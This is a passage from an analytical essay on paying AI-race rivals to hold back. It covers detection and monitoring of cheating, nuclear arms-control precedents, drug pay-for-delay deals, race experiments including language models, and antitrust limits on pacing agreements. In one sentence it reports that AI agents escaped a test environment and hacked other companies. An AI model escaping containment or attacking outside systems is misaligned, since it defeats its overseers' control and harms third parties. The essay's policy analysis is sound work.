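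Cheating is even harder to detect in time when rivals have similar resources. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost.

These dates depend on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose, and on the assumption that the leader loses its position if it is overtaken during the pause. The follower gains much less by cheating if all that matters is who reaches the most advanced AI first. In the same scenario, a leader that pauses for three years while the follower cheats is overtaken but still reaches the most advanced AI first.

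A 32 percent chance of detection is also a low standard for a government worried about survival. It deters a rival that weighs the odds as the model assumes, but a rival that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time. Reducing that success rate to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring at the start, over three times what either country would pay for.

Gan doesn't include side payments, but a small one could make the agreement last longer. Keeping the pause is worth 2.5 to each side before monitoring costs. Suppose the leader pays the follower 0.2 at the end if neither has broken the pause. The follower then has more to lose by cheating, so the agreement can last about 26 months instead of 19. But a payment of 0.3 prevents the agreement from starting. The leader then gains so little from the deal that deterring it from cheating takes more monitoring than it is willing to pay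 for.

A measure that benefits both countries avoids this problem. Gan finds that a verified commitment to do equal amounts of safety research could extend the agreement to 25.5 months, because it would make the pause safer for both countries if they kept it. The agreement would last about as long as with the payment of 0.2, without either country becoming more tempted to cheat.

### What inspections give away

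Gan cites *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), in which political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Two rivals may both want an arms limit and still reject it because inspections would reveal too much.

Under the MIRI draft, each country would report the location, type and number of the chips in its declared groups every 90 days. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that other countries could watch these sites and disable them if the owner broke the agreement. But a government that feared a surprise attack could see the same reports as a list of targets.

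This loss can make cheating more attractive. Suppose the country in the first example loses 15 in exposed secrets from continuing inspections, which stop if the deal ends. It then loses only 5 instead of 20 by getting caught, so inspectors must catch cheating 95 percent of the time to deter it, instead of 83 percent. More intrusive inspections are worthwhile only if they raise the detection rate by more than they raise the rate required.

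The devices that Aarne and Petrie describe could reduce this drawback by proving a narrow claim, such as that a training run stayed below the limit, without showing anyone the code or data. Each side would have to trust that the device had no hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two processors in each device, one made by each side, and locking the chip if their results differ. Even so, both sides would have to trust the case that protects the processors, or put one side's case inside the other's.

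Inspections can also reveal how capable a rival is, which may change how both sides race if the agreement ends. A state that learns it is far behind may drop out, as in Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model, but one that learns it is only slightly behind may decide it could win by skipping some precautions.

A model by Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough idea of when revealing capabilities makes a race safer. In the model, two teams have capabilities between 0 and 1 and care enough about winning to take some risks when neither knows its own or its rival's capability. Revealing both capabilities makes the winner safer if they differ by more than 0.5 and more dangerous if they differ by less. If capabilities are random, revealing them helps only a quarter of the time. Close rivals might therefore prefer inspectors who report only whether each side has broken the rules.

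### Checking that the leader has paid

The laggard also has to know whether it is getting what the leader promised. It can count money, but it can't easily see which discoveries or models the leader has withheld. Stafford and Trager deal with hidden discoveries by having the leader hand over technology on a fixed schedule, but the laggard still has to judge whether each delivery is worth as much as the leader claims.

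If the leader promises access to its best model, the laggard needs to know that it is getting the same model the leader uses. Scher and Thiergart discuss a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the data from both. Inspectors could compare the model inside this area with the one the leader uses to confirm that they are identical. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced government, and tests of what a model can do are still unreliable.

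Even a perfect match wouldn't prove that the leader had no better model elsewhere. For that, the laggard would need a complete list of the leader's large training runs, which would require the leader to accept the same chip controls as the laggard. The MIRI draft would provide much of this list, because it requires countries to report larger runs in advance and hand over the finished model if the treaty's technical body asks for it. Inspecting only the laggard would give the leader more privacy, but the laggard would then have to trust that the leader was paying what it had promised.

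Deterring a leader from underpaying may require a lower chance of detection than deterring a secret attempt to win the race. If withholding a model saves the leader 10 and getting caught costs it 40, a 20 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it. The chance must be much higher if the withheld model could win the race.

Aarne and Petrie considered chips that would not run a new model until its developer had shared it. They found this difficult without a trusted third party to hold the model, and thought governments would more likely enforce sharing by other means. Their devices might instead let the laggard run a shared model privately without being able to copy its weights, and prevent the leader from withdrawing it later. This would reassure a laggard that fears dependence, but a benefit that the leader can't withdraw adds nothing to *K*, so only the promise of future models would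 discourage the laggard from cheating.

### How to test whether detection is fast enough

Governments could measure much of this before signing an agreement. One government could hide 1,000 chips on its own territory, and later 10,000, and ask another country's inspectors to find them. This would test whether the uncertain middle of Scher and colleagues' range is a real weakness. A team could also split a harmless training run among several data centres, disguise it as ordinary work and see whether inspectors noticed. The tests would have to include data centres with nothing hidden, because false alarms can end an agreement too. If inspectors wrongly accused a compliant country in 5 percent of years and each accusation ended the deal, the deal would have about a 40 percent chance of collapsing this way within ten years.

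Detection times are of little use without an estimate of how quickly a cheat could catch up. To estimate this, developers could give a team an older model and a fixed number of chips, then time how long the team takes to match an existing newer model. Repeating the test each year with more chips would show how fast the time available for detection is shrinking. A separate drill could measure how long a paused laboratory takes to restart.

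Suppose inspectors find the hidden chips within seven months in 63 percent of trials, and a restart takes another month. That would deter a country with a *G* of 100 and a *K* of 60 as long as catching up takes more than eight months. In Gan's scenario, catching up takes 12 months at the start and 8.6 months after a year, so the agreement would deter that country at both points. After 18 months it would not, because catching up would take only 7.1 months.

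## What happened when rivals were paid to hold back

A drill can show how quickly inspectors find hidden chips, but it can't show whether a government that accepted payment will still be holding back ten years later. The evidence on that comes mostly from efforts to limit nuclear weapons, in which governments have offered one another technology, fuel and security promises in exchange for restraint. Drug companies have also paid competitors cash to hold back. Economists have run small experiments in which volunteers compete, but few of these let one contestant pay another.

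### The Baruch Plan

On June 14, 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. That day Bernard Baruch, its representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, offered to give up that monopoly, in a plan that Williams (2005) calls revolutionary. An international authority would own or manage the dangerous parts of the atomic industry in every country, starting with uranium mines, and would spread the peaceful benefits. Other countries would renounce the bomb and admit the authority's inspectors. The United States would destroy its bombs once the controls were working.

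Baruch had adapted a report that a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal finished that March. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report's enforcement plan used transparency and cooperation instead of immediate punishment, so it depended on Soviet goodwill. Baruch added penalties that no great power could veto. This made the plan worse for Moscow, because the Soviet Union had few allies in the UN and the veto was its only sure way to stop a vote against it.

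Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks first, then work out the controls. A LessWrong essay, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, describes Baruch's plan as asking the Soviets to accept intrusive inspections in return for a "pinky promise" of later American disarmament. The Americans had just as much reason to object to Gromyko's order, since they would have given up their advantage before anyone could check on the Soviet Union.

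Negotiations over the Baruch Plan lasted until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and the UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952. Neither side had given anything up, and inspections never began. An arms race followed, as the foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* notes.

The plan's failure is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it looks, because it is hard to say which of many obstacles caused it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined". The two governments had conflicting interests around the world, very different expectations of the talks, and a mistrust that had been growing since early 1945. By mid-1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it once had in international control, so the plan's failure shows little about what a serious offer could achieve.

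The two sides also probably disagreed about the size of the American lead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviets might need 15 or 20 years to catch up, but they needed four. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader that thinks its rival is far behind has little reason to pay much, and a laggard that knows it is close has little reason to accept what the leader offers. Both governments could have refused a deal for these reasons even if they had trusted each other completely.

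Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is only one case, and that AI today differs from the bomb in 1946 in ways that could make agreement harder or easier. Nuclear developments are easier to verify from outside than AI developments, and extra warheads add little once a country can survive an attack and strike back. AI's strategic value has no obvious plateau, so a contestant may never have enough. But the great powers of 1946 knew less about each other and had less compatible economic systems than today's. Zaidi and Dafoe still find it notable that influential people in the country with the nuclear monopoly seriously considered giving it up.

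### Civilian help in exchange for restraint

As first proposed, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) demanded restraint from countries without nuclear weapons but offered them nothing in return. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should prohibit the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to countries that lacked it. Many of those countries, including several that American intelligence had judged in 1958 to be capable of building a bomb within ten years, objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots. According to a case study by Stafford and Trager, the superpowers began revising the draft in the second half of 1967. Negotiators added two articles on sharing the benefits of peaceful nuclear energy before the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968.

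Under the final text, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear activities. In return, all members promise to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses. The five recognised nuclear powers also promise to disarm eventually, but the treaty sets no deadline, and they haven't done so.

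President Kennedy warned in 1963 of a large increase in nuclear-armed states within a decade. Today nine countries have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in force, and North Korea is the only member to have announced that it was leaving. The treaty's inspections have been less effective. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member in good standing, and inspectors learned the programme's extent only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

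Scholars dispute whether the civilian help contributed much to this record. Stafford and Trager cite Swango, who argues that when the United States ratified the treaty, it wasn't committed to helping countries that renounced the bomb and was willing to help some that stayed outside. They reply that, whatever the United States intended, the promise of help was essential to getting other countries to agree. They also cite research by Gibbons, who finds that some states joined specifically to get civilian technology. After India's 1974 nuclear explosion made the risks of such help obvious, most major suppliers would sell only to countries that had joined non-proliferation agreements.

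A more worrying objection is that the payment helped countries build the bomb. The plutonium for India's 1974 test came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Stafford and Trager cite three statistical studies, by Kroenig, by Fuhrmann, and by Brown and Kaplow, which suggest that states that receive technical help are more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. Kroenig looks at sensitive help, such as plants for making bomb material, while Brown and Kaplow look at the IAEA's own technical programme. A country that already wants a bomb has more reason to ask for help, which could explain part of the pattern.

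Fuhrmann also found that joining the treaty makes a state less likely to start a weapons programme, so offering civilian help in return for joining can still be worthwhile. Suppose the help makes a state 1.5 times as likely to start a programme, and joining the treaty halves the likelihood. The state is then 25 percent less likely to start one than with neither. But if it would have joined anyway, or gets the help without joining, the help only makes a programme more likely. A payment in technology therefore has to secure restraint that the recipient wouldn't otherwise have shown, and suppliers have to refuse everyone who won't promise it.

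Stafford and Trager see their Goldilocks effect in these negotiations. The nuclear powers paid because several countries were close enough to a bomb to be a threat, and most of the others accepted because they weren't too close. The case fits the theory, but the bomb already existed, so nobody was bargaining over who would get it first, which is what makes an AI race so hard to settle. Many of the countries that agreed not to build a bomb also had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them.

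The treaty also did little to limit competition between the superpowers that wrote it. They rewarded weaker countries for staying out of the arms race but kept adding warheads to their own long-range missiles until the late 1980s. An AI deal modelled on the NPT might similarly keep new countries from joining the race while the United States and China continued it.

### When a concession can replace a weapon

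William Spaniel's *Bargaining over the Bomb* (2019) asks why a state would keep a promise not to build nuclear weapons when it could take the concessions and build them anyway. Spaniel argues that the weapons are mostly a means of getting better terms from other states. If those states offer most of the terms in advance, the state can avoid the cost of building. The others keep making concessions because it could still build later.

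A stripped-down version, with invented numbers, shows how much a rival has to offer. Let *w* be what the state could extract each year once it had the weapon, and *k* the cost of building it. Building takes a year, during which the state gets nothing, and both sides value next year's payoff at a fraction δ of this year's. The state prefers an annual concession *x* to building when

$$x \ge \delta w - (1-\delta)k.$$

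The rival will pay up to δ*w* a year, which is what it would lose each year if the state built the weapon. With a *w* of 50, a *k* of 100 and a δ of 0.9, the state accepts anything above 35 a year and the rival will pay anything below 45. The gap of 10 is the saved cost of building, spread over the years. If the state can build in secret for a year while still receiving payments, it needs almost 39 a year to hold back.

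Concessions therefore work badly when the weapon is cheap to build, because forgoing it saves little for the two sides to divide. They can also unravel, like the cash payments in Stafford and Trager's model, if both sides expect the state to lose its ability to build the weapon. And a rival that doesn't know how much the weapon would cost may offer too little, hoping that the state is bluffing.

The formula gives a rather discouraging result for AI. Suppose winning would let a state extract 1,000 a year instead of 50. It now demands at least 890 to hold back, and the rival will pay up to 900. The range is still 10 wide, but that is now about 1 percent of the price, so even a small disagreement about what winning would bring can prevent a deal. Shared danger widens the range. If building the system would also add risk that each side counts as a loss of 50 a year, the state accepts as little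 as 840 and the rival pays up to 950.

### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992, International Atomic Energy Agency samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium, a bomb material, than it had declared. After a crisis in which the United States considered air strikes, the two countries signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994.

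North Korea agreed to freeze, and eventually dismantle, a small reactor at Yongbyon, two larger ones under construction, and the plant that extracted plutonium from their fuel. The United States agreed to arrange for two modern reactors, less suited to making bomb material, to be built with a target date of 2003. Until the first was ready, it would supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. It also promised to move towards normal relations. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze.

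The plutonium freeze held for eight years, but both sides had complaints. The oil often arrived late, and the builders didn't pour the first concrete for the new reactors until 2002. Republicans who disliked the deal had won control of Congress a few weeks after the signing. North Korea had been acquiring equipment to enrich uranium, which can provide material for a bomb without a reactor. The United States confronted North Korea about this in October 2002, and the oil shipments soon stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

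North Korea took the payments and still got the bomb, but the deal did delay the route that inspectors were watching. The two larger reactors, which could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, never operated, and inspectors monitored about 8,000 used fuel rods until the deal collapsed. A deal that monitors large data centres might similarly miss a rival's progress if it came from research that needs few chips.

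Spaniel's reasoning may explain why the deal lasted as long as it did. North Korea had frozen its plutonium plants without dismantling them, so it could threaten to restart them if the oil stopped. Leaving the plants intact also let it restart them quickly once each government had decided that the other was cheating.

### The warheads in Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads were on Ukrainian soil, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia in return for reactor fuel, relief from energy debts and American money for dismantling. In the first ten months, Ukraine was to send at least 200 warheads and receive fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, so each side could see what it was getting before it handed over much more. Stafford and Trager think civilian nuclear help was an important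 factor in Ukraine's decision.

The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996. In December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain had also promised to respect Ukraine's borders, a promise they would have to keep long after the warheads were gone. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a far larger invasion in 2022. It is uncertain whether keeping the warheads would have protected Ukraine, since it might never have been able to use them. But Ukraine received the fuel while it still had warheads to withhold, and it had none left when Russia broke the security promise.

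### Safety technology as a gift

A country may also benefit from helping a rival that promises nothing in return. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies American efforts to help other nuclear powers keep their weapons safe and secure. In the early 1960s, American officials told the Soviets about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so it made sense for the United States to share the idea without asking for anything in return.

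Ding argues that how much rivals can share depends on the technology. An engineer can understand a simple lock from a description, but a more complicated safety system may require engineers from both countries to work side by side. Working together can reveal how the weapons work, so the engineers also need to trust each other. AI safety methods probably include both kinds. A developer could publish a test for dangerous behaviour, but might have to expose much of its training process to explain why its models pass.

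Such help should reduce the risk of an accident, although nobody can count the accidents it prevented. It didn't end the nuclear competition, and it wasn't meant to. In an AI race, it would make a rival's victory less dangerous but wouldn't make the rival less eager to win. It could even speed up the race if developers moved faster because they felt safer.

### When drug companies paid competitors to wait

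Payments between companies have a much better record of keeping competitors out. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a cheap copy of a patented drug can challenge the patent before it expires. The patent holder usually sues. In a pay-for-delay settlement, it drops the case and pays the challenger to stay off the market until a set date.

Suppose a drug's patent holder earns 100 a year as the only seller. If a challenger starts selling a copy, prices fall, and the patent holder earns 20 and the challenger 15. Both companies would therefore be better off if the patent holder paid the challenger between 15 and 80 a year to stay out. The range is wide because competition would cut their combined profit from 100 to 35. The money they split comes from patients and insurers, who keep paying the higher price.

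The best-known case concerned AndroGel, a testosterone gel made by Solvay. Three companies agreed in 2006 to keep copies off the market until August 2015, 65 months before the patent expired. According to the government's complaint, Solvay agreed to pay $12 million to one company, $60 million to a second, and an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years to the third, Actavis. The companies said the money was for other services, such as marketing the gel to doctors.

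In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that such settlements can violate competition law even if the delay doesn't outlast the patent. The Court declined to presume them illegal, so judges have to examine each one. A large payment without a good explanation suggests that the patent holder is sharing its monopoly profits to avoid the risk of losing in court. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, counted 40 potential pay-for-delay deals in the 2012 fiscal year and 14 in 2015.

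The government objected to these payments because they succeeded in delaying competition. In 2010 the commission estimated that settlements with a payment delayed cheap copies by almost 17 months more than settlements without one, at a cost to consumers of $3.5 billion a year. The payments sometimes worked even when there were several challengers. Cephalon, which made the sleep-disorder drug Provigil, settled with four of them for more than $300 million in total and kept their copies off the market until 2012.

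These deals had nearly every advantage that an AI deal between governments lacks. The prize was money, so the winner could share it. A challenger that broke the agreement could not sell its drug across the country in secret, and the patent holder could sue it. A challenger that took the money lost only some income and had no reason to fear what the patent holder would do with the profits.

A payment between AI developers would most resemble a drug company paying a rival to hold back if the developers were competing mainly for customers, but competition law might then forbid it. Drug companies profit from such deals by keeping prices high. AI developers would have a better defence if their gain came from avoiding a disaster, but they would have to convince a court that it did.

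### Paying before a contest in the laboratory

Real deals differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of the payment, but experiments can do so. In Kimbrough and Sheremeta's experiment on side payments, two people compete for a prize by spending money that neither gets back. In the standard version of such a contest, if the prize is 100 and a player's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending, theory predicts that each will spend 25 and have an expected net gain of 25. Together they waste half the prize. One player could avoid this by paying the other slightly more than 25 to withdraw, and would keep nearly 75.

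The binding offers that reduced conflict in this experiment were more equal than the theory predicts. Many responders still refused them, perhaps because they cared about fairness as well as money. A government might likewise refuse a deal that would leave it better off than a race would, if the deal looked humiliating.

Kimbrough and Sheremeta also tested non-binding offers, where the recipient could take the money and compete anyway. These offers also reduced waste, though by less than the binding ones. In theory, nobody should have offered anything and every pair should have fought, so some people evidently make and honour bargains that nobody enforces. This is mildly encouraging for deals between states, but a state that trusted the wrong rival could lose its security, while players in the laboratory risked only a small sum.

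### A laboratory version of the AI race

Another experiment looks more like an AI race but doesn't allow such payments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the study. Each participant played a company competing against one other company. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also earned them more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

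The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split them. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of this rose in proportion to how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, before collecting the data, that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60. They found practically no difference. A separate test of each person's appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either. (The group with a 10 percent maximum, which they added later, seems to have chosen Unsafe somewhat more often than the others. The signs of the statistics point that way, although one caption in the paper states the reverse.)

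The clearest pattern was that players responded to their rival's choices. In the most detailed analyses, when a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of that player choosing Unsafe in the next round were about 80 to 90 percent higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 34 percent higher for each step they were behind. This result was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, there is weak evidence of the opposite pattern, with those further ahead more likely to choose it again. People who often choose Unsafe also tend to get ahead, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect. These patterns come from exploratory analysis done after the study's original predictions had failed,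 so they need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

If these findings hold up, they have two implications for payments. A laggard may become harder to restrain as it falls further behind, even though the theory of technology sharing predicts that it will welcome a deal at that point. And since one unsafe choice tends to provoke another, preventing the first may have benefits beyond its direct effect on the race.

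The effect of a sharing deal can also be calculated from the rules of the game. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each, 9 for the rounds and 50 for half the prize. If one player chooses Unsafe once, that player finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. The last column of the table shows that player's expected points if the two had agreed to split the prize equally whoever won.

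| Maximum risk of a setback | Both always play Safe | One Unsafe choice, winner takes all | One Unsafe choice, prize shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 59.7 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 56.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 54.4 |

Without sharing, a single Unsafe choice greatly increases a player's expected points even at the highest risk, which may be why the maximum risk mattered so little. With sharing, it brings no gain when the maximum risk is 60 or 90 percent and a slight gain at 10 percent, where choosing Unsafe in every round would raise the player's expected points to about 64. An experiment could easily test whether people would sign a sharing agreement and whether it would change their choices.

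Even then, the game would leave out the danger that most concerns people about AI, which is that one developer's setback could harm others. A rival's Unsafe choices can lower a player's earnings and keep it from winning the prize, but a setback hurts only the player who took the risk. If a setback could hurt both players, they might be more willing to pay for restraint, but they might also give up on safety sooner if they expected each other to be reckless anyway.

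### Language models in the same race

Researchers could test many more versions of a deal if language models behaved like people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 420 records of play by seven models with those of 340 people in the same two-player game. This game also had no payments, and the players couldn't talk to each other.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, and between 73 and 83 percent for the three Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54 percent, but it reacted to its rival much less than people did. Most models also kept to a few patterns of play. Pham and colleagues grouped similar records and found eleven common patterns, with about 13 percent of the records fitting none of them.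 All eleven patterns occurred among the people, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

Telling a model to play a very cautious or very daring executive changed its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured appetite for risk made almost no difference. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 to 27 percent of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 84 to 87 percent. Neither rate rose or fell steadily as the number of players grew.

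It is also unclear how well such models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time, and the expected payoff 17 percent. The seven models in the main comparison may do better, but a model that can't calculate what racing is worth can't judge a payment for not racing. If researchers added side payments to the game, a model's decision to accept one might depend more on how they had described its character than on the size of the offer.

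## Whether today's companies and governments could make a deal

AI companies could break competition law by accepting a payment to hold back, and a president who accepted one would have to defend it at home. Volunteers in an experiment don't need anyone's permission to accept a payment. By late 2026, several companies had called for slower progress, and the American and Chinese governments had begun to discuss AI safety, but none of the main proposals offered a rival anything in return for holding back.

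### What the companies proposed

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies. The signatories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The Decoder reports that they didn't ask for a pause and disagree among themselves. But they agreed that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, which is roughly the trust dilemma described earlier.

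*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 12, 2026) sets out three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would follow.

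*The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel, describes the global agreements Amodei has in mind, from easiest to hardest. Governments could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could agree to test models before release, or limit how fast AI systems can develop better versions of themselves. The hardest agreement would limit the overall rate of development.

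In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. He still called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

None of the three steps or five principles is a payment. The evaluators would assure each company that its competitors were also being careful, and legislation would bind companies that refused to cooperate. A government that can order a company to slow down doesn't need to pay it to do so, which may be why plans for American developers don't include compensation. No government, however, has the authority to order both the United States and China to slow down.

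### Who would lose by slowing down

Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the September essay, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta didn't. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that he argued developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models because nobody buys a dangerous product. This argument is reasonable for harm to customers, but it doesn't cover a disaster that mostly harms other people. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country would set the limits for everyone.

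If all developers slow down equally, those in front stay in front. Amodei counts this as an advantage, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A laggard may see the same feature as a reason to refuse. In the earlier example where only the laggard wanted to race, a mutual pause cost the laggard much less than the leader gained, so the leader could have paid for it. The companies that might need a payment are therefore the ones to which the pacing proposals offer least. (Musk's support doesn't fit this pattern very well, since Anthropic and OpenAI were generally considered to be ahead of his company.)

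Some companies already have a financial stake in another developer's success. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that Microsoft owns about 27 percent of OpenAI, shares its revenue until 2030 and has rights to its intellectual property until 2032. But Microsoft doesn't have to hold back its own AI development to keep these benefits. Like the unconditional shares discussed earlier, they may make losing less painful without giving Microsoft enough reason to stop competing. Making the benefits conditional on holding back could change that, but it would also draw scrutiny from competition lawyers.

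### What competition law allows

The main American law is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts use two tests. They treat price fixing, dividing up markets and bare restrictions on output as illegal *per se*, so companies can't defend them by pointing to their benefits. They judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

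Antitrust law could treat an agreement between companies to slow AI development as a restriction on output. Courts would probably be more lenient if the companies jointly funded safety research while each set its own development schedule, and a federal statute gives some joint research partial protection. But joint research wouldn't stop the companies from racing.

A safety motive may not protect a deal between companies from antitrust law. Holland & Knight cites a 1978 Supreme Court decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous work, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

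Lawyers disagree about how far this reasoning applies to AI. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output, and that the law protects restrictions necessary to a legitimate collaboration. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have limited their options by talking about slowing down, when they could have emphasised joint safety procedures and presented slower releases as a consequence.

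Paying a competitor to hold back would probably be harder to defend. The drug companies in the *Actavis* case at least had a patent dispute to settle, but AI developers would not, so a court might see the payment as a way of dividing the market.

A deal to share the winner's profits has a similar problem. In *Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against two Tucson newspapers that had fixed prices and pooled their profits. The Court objected that pooling reduced their incentive to compete, which is what a sharing deal in an AI race is supposed to do. The law can make exceptions for such deals, but newspapers needed a statute, which Congress passed the following year to exempt some of their arrangements.

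| Agreement between American developers | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| Exchange technical warnings about attacks | Low risk if they don't discuss prices, output or business plans |
| Research safety together while each sets its own pace | Rule of reason, with partial protection by statute |
| Require the same tests before release | Unclear, because the tests could delay a competitor's model |
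| Limit the speed of development | Possibly illegal *per se* |
| Pay a competitor to hold back | Probably close to dividing a market |
| Pool the winner's profits | Probably illegal without an exemption |

(The last two rows are inferences from older cases, since no court has ruled on such a deal between AI developers.)

The US government could narrow the gap between winner and loser by taxing extremely large AI profits. The tax would work much like a windfall clause but would not require an agreement between the companies. However, it would not apply to a Chinese competitor, and the companies might expect a later Congress to repeal it.

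### The request for an exemption

Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that, by early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the established companies from new competitors.

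Other officials were less dismissive of safety work. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying any leading laboratory with a concern would get a meeting. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said legitimate safety cooperation needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Altman also said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. These statements are encouraging for companies that want to share technical warnings, but they don't establish that companies may agree on how fast to develop AI.

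Companies can use a procedure called a business review to ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. The department was reportedly considering new guidance. On November 17, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts whether a coordinated slowdown deserved special protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Neither Congress nor the regulators appear to have granted an antitrust exemption by then.

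Even a favorable answer from the Justice Department wouldn't prevent private lawsuits. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that four subscribers to AI services have already sued the four companies. They claim that the companies agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. The plaintiffs accept that AI should slow down for safety, but they call the proposed cooperation a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own accountability. They would have to show that the companies made an agreement, which public support for pacing doesn't prove.

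American permission would also not apply in Europe, where the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars for agreeing not to cut emissions more than the law required. AI developers would say they were holding back a danger, not a benefit to the public as the carmakers were. A regulator who thinks competition makes AI safer might not accept that distinction.

There are serious arguments for and against the exemption. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws said that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But an exemption broad enough to allow payments could let two leading companies pay smaller ones to leave the market and then race each other. A narrower exemption might allow payments only if every leading developer joined and outside evaluators confirmed the slowdown, and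 it might expire unless Congress renewed it.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

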